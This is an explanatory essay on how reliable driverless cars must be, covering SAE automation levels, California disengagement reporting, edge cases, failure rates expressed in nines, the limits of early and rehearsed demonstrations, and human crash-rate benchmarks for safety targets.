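# Rare driving situations and the reliability that driverless cars need

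## What changes when nobody is at the wheel

A driverless car uses its own sensors and software to drive on public roads, and nobody in the car or watching continuously from elsewhere is responsible for taking over. By 1995, engineers had cars that steered themselves for almost all of a long journey, but paid rides with nobody at the wheel became common only in the 2020s. By August 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver in the car, which it calls rider-only miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The early prototypes could already handle ordinary lane-following. Far more of the work since then has gone into handling situations that are each rare, and into making failures rare enough that nobody needs to sit ready to correct the car.

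### Who catches the error

A car on sale today may steer, brake and accelerate by itself for hours on a motorway and still not be driverless, because its driver has to watch the road the whole time. The standard terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers, and California has written them into its rules. The taxonomy's term for driver assistance is "driver support". The driver has to supervise the feature, which means monitoring it, correcting it when it acts wrongly and doing any part of the driving it leaves undone. For example, if adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car ahead, lets the gap close in a bend, the driver has to brake.

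The taxonomy has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. Level 1 features either steer or control speed, and Level 2 features do both. The driver must supervise at both levels. From Level 3 up, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system may still alert a person, normally in the driver's seat, who must then take over. Level 4 systems don't need that person within a limited set of conditions, and Level 5 systems don't have those limits. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4.

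The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for driverless operation. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language version of the scheme, distinguishes the two levels by why a car might prompt you to drive. At Level 3 you must respond to keep the car safe, while at Level 4 you need to respond only to reach your destination.

SAE International's levels of driving automation are based on what the designers expect the human to do, and they set no requirement for how well the system drives. A good Level 2 system may run for hundreds of miles without a correction, while a poor Level 4 prototype makes a mistake every few miles.

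A driverless car has to handle every situation it meets or stop safely, and that includes its own breakdowns. In one of SAE's examples, a faulty brake caliper pulls the car to the left. With a Level 2 feature engaged, the driver notices the drift and steers back or switches the feature off. At Level 4, the software has to recognise the drift, correct it and carry on in a restricted mode until it has brought the car to a suitable stop. SAE calls the response to such a breakdown the fallback, and treats it as a separate ability from driving. A system that can pull over by itself when there is a clear shoulder, but not when there is none, is still Level 3.

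The industry disagrees about whether driver assistance can become driverless operation through steady improvement. Electrek reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* that Waymo calls that route a "false summit", and interprets the phrase as a rebuke to Tesla and its Full Self-Driving system. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, but there is also a clear basis for the warning. When a driver corrects an error in time, the journey ends as it would have without the error, so a run of smooth supervised journeys understates how much the car would have to do for itself.

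### Limits, stops and the people who remain

Developers can design a driverless car for only certain roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours, which together are called its operational design domain. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Any claim about a car's reliability holds only inside the domain where that reliability was measured. Conditions can change during a trip, as when rain starts or the lane lines are too worn to see, and a driverless car has to notice this without help.

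When the car cannot or should not continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. Depending on what has failed and where, it may park on the shoulder and call for help or stop in its lane. A car stopped in a traffic lane is safer than one driving with failed sensors, but it blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it.

People also support driverless cars from a distance. In remote assistance, the car's system requests advice from a person elsewhere and then carries it out itself. In an example from SAE, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes directly.

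Before a company runs cars with nobody at the wheel, it tests them with a safety driver, who watches the road and the system and takes over when the system errs. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they apply to run a commercial service. The rules in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require 50,000 miles in each testing phase for light vehicles.

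A disengagement is a moment in testing when the system hands over to the safety driver or the driver overrides it. California has made companies report these since 2014, and the press has often used the totals to rank companies. The legal definition, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, covered cases where the technology detected a failure or where safe operation required the driver to take control. Somebody had to judge what safety required, so a cautious safety driver will produce more disengagements than a relaxed one in the same car. The California DMV warned against comparing companies in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which covers the year to November 2025. Services running under deployment permits did not have to report disengagements.

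The rules California adopted in April 2026 drop the disengagement count. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the count "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies must now report takeovers that follow a malfunction or degradation of the system, along with hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck. A disengagement count shows how often a person stepped in, but finding out how often a crash would otherwise have followed requires reconstructing each case.

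### Edge cases and the long tail

Safety drivers are useful when a car meets a situation its developers did not prepare it for, usually called an edge case. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the safety engineer Phil Koopman, defines an edge case as a situation with too few examples in the training data, or none. Most people use the term for odd events, but under this definition even a situation that looks common to a human observer can be an edge case, because driving systems learn much of what they do from recorded examples. For instance, people in bright yellow clothing were an edge case for one early perception system. Koopman's team found that it had trouble detecting them, apparently because its developers had trained it in neither rain nor construction zones, where such clothing is common.

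Such gaps can be hard to spot from outside. If the training data come from dry roads and wet roads, the system may arbitrarily treat a road that is still damp after rain as either one. A scene can also be unfamiliar only because it combines familiar things in a new way. Koopman describes a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, where the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If the person is a road worker holding a portable sign, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent data set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may include very few examples of a road worker holding a portable stop sign.

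Tech Brew (2026) reports that many robotaxi incidents, such as Waymo's difficulties around school buses, are not edge cases because the situations are relatively common. Under Koopman's definition, they are edge cases if the training data include few examples of them. His definition is more useful to engineers because they can inspect a data set but not how surprising the public finds a situation. However, he stretches it when he adds that every mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. A bad planning rule might cause a car to err in a situation that the training data cover well, and a term that includes every mistake doesn't help engineers locate the problem. The term is useful in its narrower sense of a situation that is missing from, or rare in, the system's training and testing.

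Edge cases are each rare, but there are so many kinds that together they account for much of the risk. They are called the long tail, after the low, stretched-out end of a frequency chart. If there were 10,000 kinds of hazard and each turned up once in 100 million miles, a test fleet could drive for years without meeting a particular one. But a car would meet some hazard from the group every 10,000 miles on average.

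Koopman compares collecting driving data to buying lottery tickets to learn what they pay. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets has roughly a 1 in 290 chance of containing a winner. Anyone relying on that sample alone would probably conclude that the prize does not exist. He calls severe crashes a kind of inverse lottery win because they are rare per mile but far too harmful to leave out.

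### Failure rates and nines

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated severity per mile or per hour. Its inverse is the average distance or time between failures. The severity must be stated because a needless stop and a fatal crash are both failures, but nobody would accept them equally often. Crash rates are usually compared with the human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads.

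Converting between miles and hours takes only an average speed:

failures per hour = failures per mile × miles per hour

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2025) found that US drivers averaged 31.1 miles and 60.4 minutes at the wheel each day in 2024, or about 31 mph. At that speed, one failure per 1,000 miles equals 0.031 failures per hour, or one every 32 hours. At 65 mph on a motorway, the same rate per mile means one every 15 hours. A slow city fleet will therefore look better against a motorway fleet when failures are counted per hour rather than per mile.

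Engineers often give reliability as a percentage and count the nines in it, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If *p* is the share of attempts that fail, the number of nines is −log₁₀ *p*, so each additional nine means a tenth as many failures.

A system that handles 99.9% of one-mile stretches fails about once every 1,000 miles. The Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026) reports that the average licensed driver in the US covered 13,735 miles in 2024, or about 1,145 miles a month, so the system would fail an average driver about once a month. The failures would not be evenly spaced. If each mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving 1,000 miles without a failure is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, while some other 1,000-mile stretches would include two or three failures.

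| One-mile stretches handled | Miles between failures | Hours between failures at 31 mph | Time between failures for one average driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 3.2 | 3 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 32 | 4 weeks |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 320 | 9 months |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 3,200 | 7 years |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 73 years |

One driver might never see a failure that happens once per million miles. A fleet that drove 200 million miles would see about 200, and at three nines it would see 200,000. Developers cannot simply wait for events that rare, so they also use accelerated evaluation, in which they deliberately make dangerous events more frequent and then adjust the measured failure rate to account for the increase.

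A reliability percentage means little without a unit. Russell Ong, who leads product management at the data-labelling firm iMerit, told Tech Brew that carmakers had learned the bar is "closer to 99.997%" than to 99.9%, but the quotation does not include a unit. If the unit is miles, 99.997% allows one failure in about 33,000 miles. If it is trips of the average length in the AAA survey, just under 13 miles, it allows one in about 425,000 miles. If it is seconds of driving, it allows one about every nine hours, or less than 300 miles at ordinary speeds.

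In an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the former Tesla AI lead described a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it would explain why progress seems to slow down. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine failures from every 1,000 miles, while going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine from every 10,000 for the same effort.

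Developers of a driverless service face a series of tasks in a rough order. They have to work out what a demonstration measured, set a target failure rate, find rare situations and train the system on them, and then test how close it is to the target. After that, they restrict where it drives, staff the remote help and judge the operating record.

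## What early demonstrations measured and what they left out

In 1995, a research team in Germany and another in the United States each let a computer steer a car for about 1,000 miles or more on public roads. The share of the journey the computer handled became a common way to report such drives. This figure is easy to misread because it leaves out how often a person stepped in, what would have happened if they hadn't, and how many attempts came before the one reported.

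### The long drives of 1995

Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich took its test car, VaMP, from Munich to Odense, Denmark, in November 1995. The car controlled its own steering and speed, using black-and-white cameras and software that detected edges in the images. According to Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, Dickmanns's own account, it covered more than 1,600 km this way. It usually travelled at 80 to 130 km/h, reached 180 km/h on one empty stretch, and very rarely strayed more than 20 cm from the middle of its lane.

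The car carried out more than 400 lane changes, but the safety driver triggered them because the computer did not watch the road behind. At top speed, the safety driver also looked out for distant obstacles. The team made the trip to collect statistics and identified six things to improve. One was colour vision, which the car needed at construction sites, where yellow lines run beside the usual white ones. The main conclusion was that the next system should be able to detect its own errors at every level, from finding edges to choosing a manoeuvre.

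The American drive took place that July, when Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan they had equipped for less than $20,000. They called the trip "No Hands Across America". Their program, RALPH, found the centre of the lane from markings, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead. *Back to the Future* (Jochem, 2015) reports that RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The figure covers only steering because the researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, as the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* mentions in brackets. By today's SAE definitions, RALPH would be a Level 1 feature and VaMP's system Level 2, so both needed a supervising driver for the whole trip.

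Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) lists low sun, shadows and new paving without lane markings among the conditions that forced the researchers to take the wheel. All three are ordinary conditions that a human driver would hardly remember.

### Taking the percentage apart

The 98.2% leaves 52 miles that people steered, but it doesn't tell us how many times they took over. That depends on how long they kept the wheel each time:

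| Average distance steered by a person per takeover | Takeovers | Miles steered by RALPH per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 26 miles | 2 | 1,400 |
| 1 mile | 52 | 54 |
| 0.1 mile | 520 | 5.4 |

The university's list of causes makes the first row unlikely, but the percentage is consistent with all three rows. The percentage also gives long takeovers the most weight, even when they are harmless. A driver who steers through five miles of roadworks as a precaution lowers it 50 times as much as one who grabs the wheel for a tenth of a mile to avoid a lorry.

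For the same reason, RALPH's 98.2% shouldn't be treated as a measure of reliability in nines. A system that handled 98.2% of one-mile stretches would fail about once every 56 miles, but RALPH's percentage is consistent with a takeover every five miles or every thousand.

Dickmanns's account is more informative because it includes the lengths of uninterrupted driving. VaMP drove more than 100 km without a break five times, and its longest stretch was about 160 km. Those five stretches total at most 800 km, which leaves at least 800 km driven in stretches of 100 km or less. There must have been at least eight of these shorter stretches, and so at least a dozen interruptions overall. Some may have been fuel stops, but these figures still give a much better idea of the car's limits than a percentage would.

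Engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA later gave the percentage a formula. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a neural network that steered from camera images, which they first scored in a simulator:

autonomy = (1 − number of interventions × 6 seconds ÷ elapsed seconds) × 100

An intervention occurred whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre line. Each one counted as six seconds, the time the engineers assumed a person would need to retake control, re-centre the car and restart the system. A car that needed an intervention once a minute would therefore still score 90%.

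*A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that the network reached 98% on a 20 km drive in New Jersey. If the same formula applies, that is one intervention every five minutes. The bottom row of the table applies the formula to the 1995 crossing, converting the six seconds it counts per intervention to a tenth of a mile, the distance a car covers in that time at 60 mph.

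The percentage also doesn't show how much of the driving the computer does. In 2015, the car-parts supplier Delphi sent an Audi across the United States. Durbin (2015), in *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*, reported that the car steered itself 99% of the time and that drivers took control only in very tricky situations, such as a construction zone. That figure is less than one percentage point higher than RALPH's 98.2% from 20 years earlier, but people worked the pedals all the way in 1995, while Carnegie Mellon University, whose spin-off company wrote the Audi's software, describes the 99% as a share of the driving.

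### The DARPA races

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a series of races for vehicles with nobody aboard. Fifteen vehicles attempted a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert on March 13, 2004, and the best one covered about 7 miles. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) also describes the second race, on October 8, 2005, in which five of 23 finalists completed a 132-mile desert course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won with an average speed of 19.1 mph.

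DARPA made the 2005 race hard to rehearse by closing the area to the teams more than two months beforehand and revealing the exact route only two hours before each team's start. It also published how far every finalist got, which organizers of demonstrations rarely do. The 18 vehicles that dropped out had covered between 1 and 81 miles. The 23 finalists drove 1,112 miles in total, or 62 miles for each dropout, but a film of Stanley alone would have shown 132 miles without a failure.

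The qualifying round shows how much a second or third attempt helps. DARPA gave 43 teams at least three tries each at a 2.5-mile course on a California speedway. Twenty-three teams finished at least one run, but only five completed all three. More than half the teams could therefore have released a video of a successful run, though most of those 23 could not repeat it reliably.

DARPA found videos useful for choosing teams. It asked applicants for a five-minute video of their vehicle, and at least two technical staff graded each of the 136 it received. Teams with high video scores tended to do better in the race. These videos were easier to compare than most publicity films because every team had the same brief and the graders used set criteria. They helped to rank the vehicles but couldn't show how often any vehicle would fail.

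The desert course had tunnels, tight turns and a steep pass beside a sheer drop, but no pedestrians or ordinary traffic. DARPA set the speed limits, and a crew followed each vehicle with a remote emergency stop. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic rules and moving cars, some with human drivers, on the streets of a closed air base in California. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon's car, Boss, won. The organisers still decided who else would be on the road, so the race couldn't show how the cars would cope on public streets.

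### Chosen routes and repeated attempts

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, returned to public roads in 2009. Its first goals included ten California routes of 100 miles each, which the car had to complete without the safety driver taking over. The team finished all ten in 2010. This was a harder test than measuring the percentage of miles the car steered itself, because a single takeover meant the run failed. But the team could retry a failed route, so the result shows only that the car completed each route at least once.

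Suppose takeovers happen at random, on average once every *M* miles. The chance of driving *L* miles without one is e^(−L/M), so a car needs e^(L/M) attempts on average to do it. A car that needs help every 100 miles on average would take about 2.7 attempts to complete a 100-mile route, or about 27 to complete ten such routes. A car that needs help every 50 miles would take about 74 attempts to complete the ten. Both cars could end up with the same ten clean runs, and only the number of failed attempts would show which was better.

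Rehearsal probably improves a car's performance on the chosen route faster than this model suggests, because failures tend to recur at the same junction or faded lane line and engineers can fix them between attempts. These fixes may not improve the car's performance on other routes.

Tesla's October 2016 video is the best-documented case of a chosen and rehearsed run. It showed a Model X driving through side streets, onto a highway and into a parking lot. An opening caption stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that "The car is driving itself." Fortune (2016) reported that in a second video, released in November, the car slowed for a swerving bicycle and stopped for pedestrians without human intervention.

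In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about the October video in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. He said Tesla had used 3D mapping on a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to its headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence while the team was trying to show that it could park with nobody inside (Reuters, via Claims Journal, 2023). Electrek (2023) adds that Tesla drove the route many times to get one run without a disengagement, and that all the miles in Tesla's 2016 test data came from the few weeks before the video.

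Elluswamy testified that the video was meant to show "what was possible to build into the system". That is a reasonable purpose for a demonstration, and one clean run shows that a car can complete that route under those conditions. However, the caption used the present tense to describe what the car was doing. Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?*, points out that neither Tesla nor its chief executive, Elon Musk, mentioned the failed runs in the video or in public comments, so viewers could not tell how many attempts had come before the one they were watching.

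Location and weather can also make a car look more capable than it is. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls saying in 2016 that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. Writing in 2023, he thought rain and snow had become less of a problem but that there were still no truly self-driving cars. Waymo's service has since made that second judgement out of date, but his remark about Palo Alto still applies to any demonstration filmed in easy conditions.

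These demonstrations, even the unrehearsed ones, were all far too short to show that a car rarely has serious failures. Delphi's 3,400 miles are about what an average US driver covers in three months, and most people, including many bad drivers, go that long without a crash.

### Disengagement reports

California's disengagement reports corrected two faults of the percentage. They counted takeovers regardless of length, and they covered a company's whole year of testing on the state's public roads, including the bad days. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) accordingly presents miles per disengagement as a way to compare the real-world performance of different systems, but acknowledges that the measure has shortcomings.

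Disengagement rates depend partly on where each company chooses to test. Suppose two companies have identical cars that disengage once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 500 miles downtown. If the first company does 90% of its driving in the suburbs and the rest downtown, it will report about 3,400 miles per disengagement. If the second does the reverse, it will report about 550. The second company will look about six times worse, although it is probably learning more about rare situations.

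The reports also left out a lot of driving, because the California DMV did not require companies to include private roads, other states, simulation or systems below Level 3. Companies with permits to test logged more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, but that count excluded deployed services. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The reports therefore contained less information about a company as it moved from testing to carrying paying passengers.

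Companies may have counted different events as disengagements. The legal definition covered only technology failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the California DMV later described the reports as covering any deactivation. A company that used the narrower definition would have reported fewer disengagements for the same driving.

The old reports are still useful for following one company over time if its roads and its instructions to safety drivers stayed much the same. They also describe where and under what conditions the system gave up control.

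The reports for the year to November 2025 will probably be the last full set, because California approved new rules on April 28, 2026. Companies had argued for the change because they thought routine events might be overreported. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires the new monthly reports to give the time, the location and a plain-language description of the cause for each takeover that follows a system failure, even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. This requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval.

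The new rules also rely less on a safety driver's judgement by requiring companies to report hard braking during testing, which sensors can record directly. Companies must file a report when the automated system brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. Monthly mileage totals will make it possible to calculate rates. According to the State Assembly's paper, reports of mileage, system failures and stuck vehicles will also cover deployed services.

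The new rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. It is unclear whether this includes cases where a car with no faulty parts misreads a road worker's portable stop sign and the test driver steps in. The reporting form lists construction and the actions of other road users among the causes, so the DMV may intend to include such cases. But if companies read "malfunction" narrowly, many takeovers caused by edge cases will go unreported.

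## Setting the failure rate a driverless car must meet

A developer can tell from a falling number of takeovers that a test car is improving, but needs a target to judge whether it is safe enough to carry people with nobody at the wheel. Most targets start from the crash rates of human drivers, because the cars would replace those drivers and governments have counted their crashes for decades. The developer then has to decide which crashes to count, which drivers to compare the car with and how much safer it should be.

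### How often people crash

In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads, according to the *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. That is 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one every 84 million miles. Crashes injured 74 people per 100 million miles, and police recorded 6.18 million crashes of all kinds, or about 188 per 100 million miles.

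Engineers often set safety targets per hour instead. At an average of 30 mph:

1.19 deaths per 100 million miles × 30 miles per hour ≈ 3.6 deaths per 10 million hours

That is roughly 4 deaths per 10 million hours of driving, or one every 2.8 million hours. Someone who drove an hour a day would need more than 7,000 years to drive that long.

The human rate also changes from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) reports 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025, so a car 10% safer than the average driver of 2021 would have been more dangerous than the average driver of 2025. The latest figure is 1.02 for the first half of 2026 (NHTSA, *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*), but the second half of the year is usually deadlier.

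A fleet operator counts every crash that one of its cars is in. When two cars collide there is one crash, but two vehicles have been in it, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. The US National Safety Council, or NSC, lists NHTSA's estimates of these. Dividing them by the 3,294 billion miles that Americans drove in 2024 gives much higher rates than the crash counts do:

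| Police-reported outcome, US, 2024 | Crashes per 100 million miles | Vehicles in crashes per 100 million miles | Miles driven per vehicle in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 1.1 | 1.7 | 59 million |
| Injury | 51 | 93 | 1.1 million |
| Any severity | 188 | 332 | 300,000 |

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) write in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* that matching Germany's average driver would require fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours. At 30 mph, the average US vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 10,000 hours and in a fatal one about every 2 million hours. The German figure falls between the two, so a developer who adopted it without checking what counts as an accident could set a target that is far too strict or far too lenient.

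### Missing reports and uneven roads

Police records leave out many crashes, mostly minor ones. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimated that about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. By these estimates, the true number of crashes is 2.5 times the recorded number for property damage and about 1.47 times for injuries. Applying these corrections to the 2024 records gives about 13.7 million crashes, close to the 13.1 million that NSC estimates by its own method.

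Driverless fleets report far more of their minor crashes than human drivers do. NHTSA requires fleet operators to report crashes well below the threshold for a police report (*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026). In about 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a bump. Comparing all of a fleet's reported collisions with police-reported human crashes would therefore make the fleet look much worse than it is.

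The correction can also make the target too easy if it overstates how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo applies the 32% correction to its human benchmark for injury crashes and acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. It leaves its benchmarks for serious injuries and airbag deployments uncorrected. Those outcomes are a more reliable basis for a target because people usually report them, but they happen less often, so a fleet has to drive further to measure their rate.

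Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, based its human benchmark on a study of 5.6 million miles of recorded driving by ride-hail drivers in a city, instead of on police reports. The recordings could capture crashes that nobody reported, so they are better evidence on minor crashes. But at the national rate, 5.6 million miles would include only about five vehicles in police-reported injury crashes and probably none in a fatal crash.

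Human drivers' crash rates also vary greatly with place and time. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* compares the 50 most populous US urban areas and finds that vehicles in Memphis were in fatal crashes 7.5 times as often per mile as those in Boston. Surface streets had 2.3 times the fatal-crash rate of freeways, and weekend nights had 6.2 times that of weekday daytimes. For freeways alone, *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* gives injury-crash rates of 2.4 per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix.

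A national average can therefore be too strict a standard for a city fleet's injury crashes and too lenient for its fatal ones. Waymo puts the human benchmark for injury crashes on surface streets at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, after weighting each city's rate towards the areas where its cars drive most. The national rate, with the same correction for under-reporting, is about 1.4. A car in San Francisco could match the local drivers and still be in injury crashes nearly five times as often as the average US vehicle. But the fatal-crash study found that rates in the big urban areas were generally below the national average, so a city fleet that only matched the national rate could kill more people than the drivers it replaced.

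### Why a takeover is not a crash

Test fleets' takeover rates look alarming beside these figures. Nuro, which develops driving software, recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in California in 2025, or one every 646 miles, according to Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that used California DMV data. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reports that Waymo had the lowest rate in the state's reports for the year to November 2020, with one disengagement every 29,945 miles.

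Dividing the human distance between crashes by the distance between takeovers gives the size of the gap. The brackets give it in orders of magnitude, or nines:

| Human benchmark | Gap from Nuro's 2025 takeover rate | Gap from Waymo's 2020 takeover rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any police-reported crash | 470 times (2.7) | 10 times (1.0) |
| Injury crash | 1,700 times (3.2) | 36 times (1.6) |
| Fatal crash | 92,000 times (5.0) | 2,000 times (3.3) |

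If every takeover had prevented a death, Nuro's cars would have needed five more nines to match human drivers. But most takeovers prevent nothing so serious. Some are precautions, and in other cases the car would have corrected itself or another driver would have braked. Even a collision might only have dented a bumper. The relation is:

crashes per mile = takeovers per mile × share of takeovers that would have ended in a crash

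Nuro's cars would match the human rate of police-reported crashes only if no more than one takeover in 470 would have ended in such a crash had the safety driver not intervened. For fatal crashes, the limit is one in 92,000. The 244 takeovers in Nuro's report are too few to show that its cars meet either limit, even if engineers reconstructed every takeover perfectly. The formula also leaves out errors that a safety driver fails to notice or corrects too late, so developers have to add the crashes that happened during testing.

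*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats studies that relate crashes to miles driven as stronger evidence of comparative safety than reports of operational events. But a developer who has not yet run cars without safety drivers has no such crash record and must set the target failure rate without one.

### How much better than a human

The most permissive serious proposal is to allow driverless cars once they are slightly safer than the average driver. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, argued for it in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures and compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the futures, often hundreds of thousands more over several decades. This is because people keep dying in ordinary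 crashes while developers perfect their cars, and cars already on the road can improve through use.

Much of that benefit would come well after the release, once the cars have become much safer and replaced much more human driving. If cars 10% safer than average had driven 1% of US miles in 2024, they would have prevented about 39 deaths. Kalra and Groves's argument is therefore weaker if early cars improve slowly, or if a few shocking crashes lead governments to ban them.

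Another problem with the average is that it includes drunk drivers. NHTSA attributes 30% of the deaths in 2024 to crashes in which at least one driver was over the usual legal alcohol limit. Without those deaths, the rate falls from 1.19 to 0.83 per 100 million miles. The true rate for sober driving is somewhat higher, because the mileage still includes the miles that drunk people drove. A driverless car that beat the average by 10% would have a rate of 1.07, so a sober person might be safer driving than riding in it.

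Britain has chosen a stricter comparison. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. The phrase resembles the test for careless driving in British law. The best justification for this standard is consistency. The law doesn't excuse careless motorists just because many others drive carelessly, so it is hard to see why it should excuse a company. Popov and colleagues also expect that the real target will be to outperform good drivers.

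Nobody publishes a crash rate for careful and competent drivers. Excluding drunk drivers helps, but the remaining group still includes people who are tired, speeding or looking at their phones. The British standard is easier to apply to a particular situation, where engineers can ask what a good driver would have done, than to a year of driving.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a far stricter target in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They put the human rate at one death per million hours of driving and argued that society would accept driverless cars only if they cut it a thousandfold, to one per billion hours, a figure drawn partly from aviation standards. At the 2024 death rate and a speed of 30 mph, human drivers do better than one death per million hours, so meeting the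 target would require about a 360-fold improvement.

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Hours per death at 30 mph | US deaths a year at 2024 mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver, 2024 | 1.19 | 2.8 million | 39,254 |
| 10% better than average | 1.07 | 3.1 million | 35,300 |
| Average without drink-driving deaths | 0.83 | 4.0 million | 27,350 |
| One death per billion hours | 0.0033 | 1 billion | 110 |

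There are good reasons to ask for much more than a small improvement. People tend to forgive a machine less readily than a person, and every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one mistake can recur across a whole city. But no developer could confirm a rate of one death per billion hours by test driving before release. A car also could not achieve that rate alone on roads full of human drivers, since it can be hit from behind while waiting at a red light. To address this second problem, the Mobileye paper sets out formal rules for assigning blame and requires that the car never cause a crash through its own decisions.

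The figure works better as a design goal for errors within the car's control than as a condition for release. Beating the average driver is a sensible minimum, provided the average is measured on the same roads and at the same hours as the car drives. The car's behavior in a given situation is better judged against a careful and competent driver, because that standard doesn't excuse mistakes on the grounds that people make them too.

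### What an average can hide

A car can meet any of these targets on average and still drive unacceptably in some situations. Koopman wants robotaxis to be acceptably safe in every respect that matters to the people affected. He objects to relying on an average because it can hide reckless acts and risk that has shifted from one group of people to another.

Pedestrian deaths illustrate the second problem. NHTSA counted 7,080 in 2024. Suppose driverless cars took over all US driving, halved every other kind of road death and doubled the number of pedestrians killed. Total deaths would fall by 23%, to about 30,200. The cars would easily meet a requirement to be 10% better than average, but they would kill more than 7,000 additional pedestrians, many of whom would never have chosen to ride in a driverless car.

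Reckless acts are a problem even when nobody gets hurt. A car that occasionally runs a red light may have a good crash record for a long time because the junctions happened to be empty. Koopman counts such an event as a safety failure, whatever the outcome, and warns that "Getting lucky doesn't scale." Similarly, an excellent record over the previous ten years would not lead a court to acquit a human driver of running a red light.

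Those who favour an average reply that the lives it saves are just as real. In the example, about 9,000 fewer people would die each year, and a rule that no group may be worse off would forbid the change. Human traffic doesn't distribute risk fairly either. According to NHTSA, motorcyclists, pedestrians and others outside a vehicle's cabin made up 38% of road deaths in 2024, up from 20% in 1996. If analysts divide the victims into enough groups, some group will look worse off by chance alone.

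This reply supports using the average as one test, but it does not show that the average is enough. Engineers could often fix the fault that endangers pedestrians without giving up the other gains, but they will look for it only if somebody checks the results for pedestrians separately. Waymo makes that check possible for its service by publishing separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

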